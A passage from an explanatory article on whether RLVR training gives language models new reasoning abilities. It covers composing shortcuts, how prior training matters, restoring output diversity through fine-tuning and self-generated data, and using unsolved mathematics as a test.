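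Training on easier problems can make such a gain possible. Suppose a solution needs three shortcuts, each with a probability of 1%. The model would find the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If easier problems reward each shortcut separately until its probability reaches 50%, the model would find it about once in eight attempts.

A similar experiment trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. The starting model rarely solved circuits that required shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After RLVR, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required.

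These results refute the strongest version of Yue and colleagues' claim, that RLVR can only select from complete solutions the base model already produces at a practical rate. But the length limit made the problems too hard for the starting models. With more tokens, those models might have solved many of them step by step, so the experiments are clearer evidence of a new ability to compress reasoning than of a new idea.

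The starting model's training also mattered. In the letter task, shortcuts emerged reliably only if pretraining had included chains of successive reductions. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar condition for problems that link several calculations. Reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chains of three to five parts if its earlier training had included two-part chains. Without those examples, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. This conflicts with the finding by Lifan Yuan and colleagues that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had.

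Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer to this dispute depends on the base model's abilities. If the model already produces complete solutions, training amplifies them. If it has the component skills but rarely combines them, it may first need a few worked examples. If it lacks the skills, it must acquire them in some other way. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some that had mastered every component still failed to improve when they never sampled a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised training on combinations then allowed large gains.

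*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar consensus that new behaviour is most likely to appear near the edge of what the base model can do. It also cites a proof that a family of these training methods cannot make progress on a problem that the model has no chance of answering correctly. The effect is almost the same if the chance is too small for a correct answer to appear during training, unless learning on other problems raises that chance.

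### Recovering lost diversity

Fine-tuning can restore some of the variety that earlier training removed. Instruct started from the fine-tuned version of Think, and further fine-tuning on data from more sources recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety of meaning.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on people's answers to three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, in three of the models, two answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. With enough data, all four models came close to the human level. On programming problems, models that started out more varied than human programmers also moved towards the human level.

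The gap between how often two model answers match and how often two human answers match is provably no larger than the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01 and two people give the same answer 30% of the time, two answers from the model must match between 20% and 40% of the time. A model that learns the human distribution well enough therefore can't remain collapsed. But the human answers come from outside the model, so this doesn't show that a closed self-training loop would correct itself.

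RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, restored variety with text the model wrote itself. They used strategies from *How to Solve It* by George Pólya, who also introduced the urn. They prompted Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to solve each of about 7,100 school mathematics problems with different strategies, such as working backwards or splitting the problem into parts. They kept correct solutions that followed the requested strategy, fine-tuned the model on up to 64 of these solutions per problem, and then applied RLVR.

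Compared with RLVR alone, this raised pass@64 by 2.3 to 6.6 percentage points on six mathematics benchmarks. The largest gain, on AIME 2025, was about two more problems out of 30. Fine-tuning on correct solutions without asking for different strategies raised average pass@1 from 11.1% to 13.0% before any RLVR, but left pass@64 at 46.3%. The model wrote all of this text, but people supplied the strategies and worked examples, and separate checks selected the solutions.

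Changing only the sampling temperature is less effective. d'Aliberti and colleagues tried temperatures up to 2 on a small model trained with RLVR, and in graph colouring two correct answers differed at most about 2% of the time on average. When training instead stored one example of each correct solution and rehearsed them all equally, the figure was 56%. This method can preserve only solutions that the model has found at least once. Combining answers from different models also helps, because they tend to favour different solutions. For every pair among the seven commercial models, four answers from each together contained more distinct solutions than eight answers from one model did on average.

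### New mathematics as a test

If a heavily trained model proves a result no one had proved before, its training has not confined it to repeating known results. But the proof doesn't show how varied the model's approaches are, because a proof needs only one successful approach. A model that relied on a few powerful techniques could solve many open problems and still never try the techniques that other problems require.

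Failures are also hard to interpret, because an unsolved problem may be too difficult for any approach the model could try, or it may need an approach the model no longer samples. To tell which, researchers could classify repeated attempts by technique, compare them with the base model's attempts, and test whether a prompt that suggests a missing technique leads to a proof.
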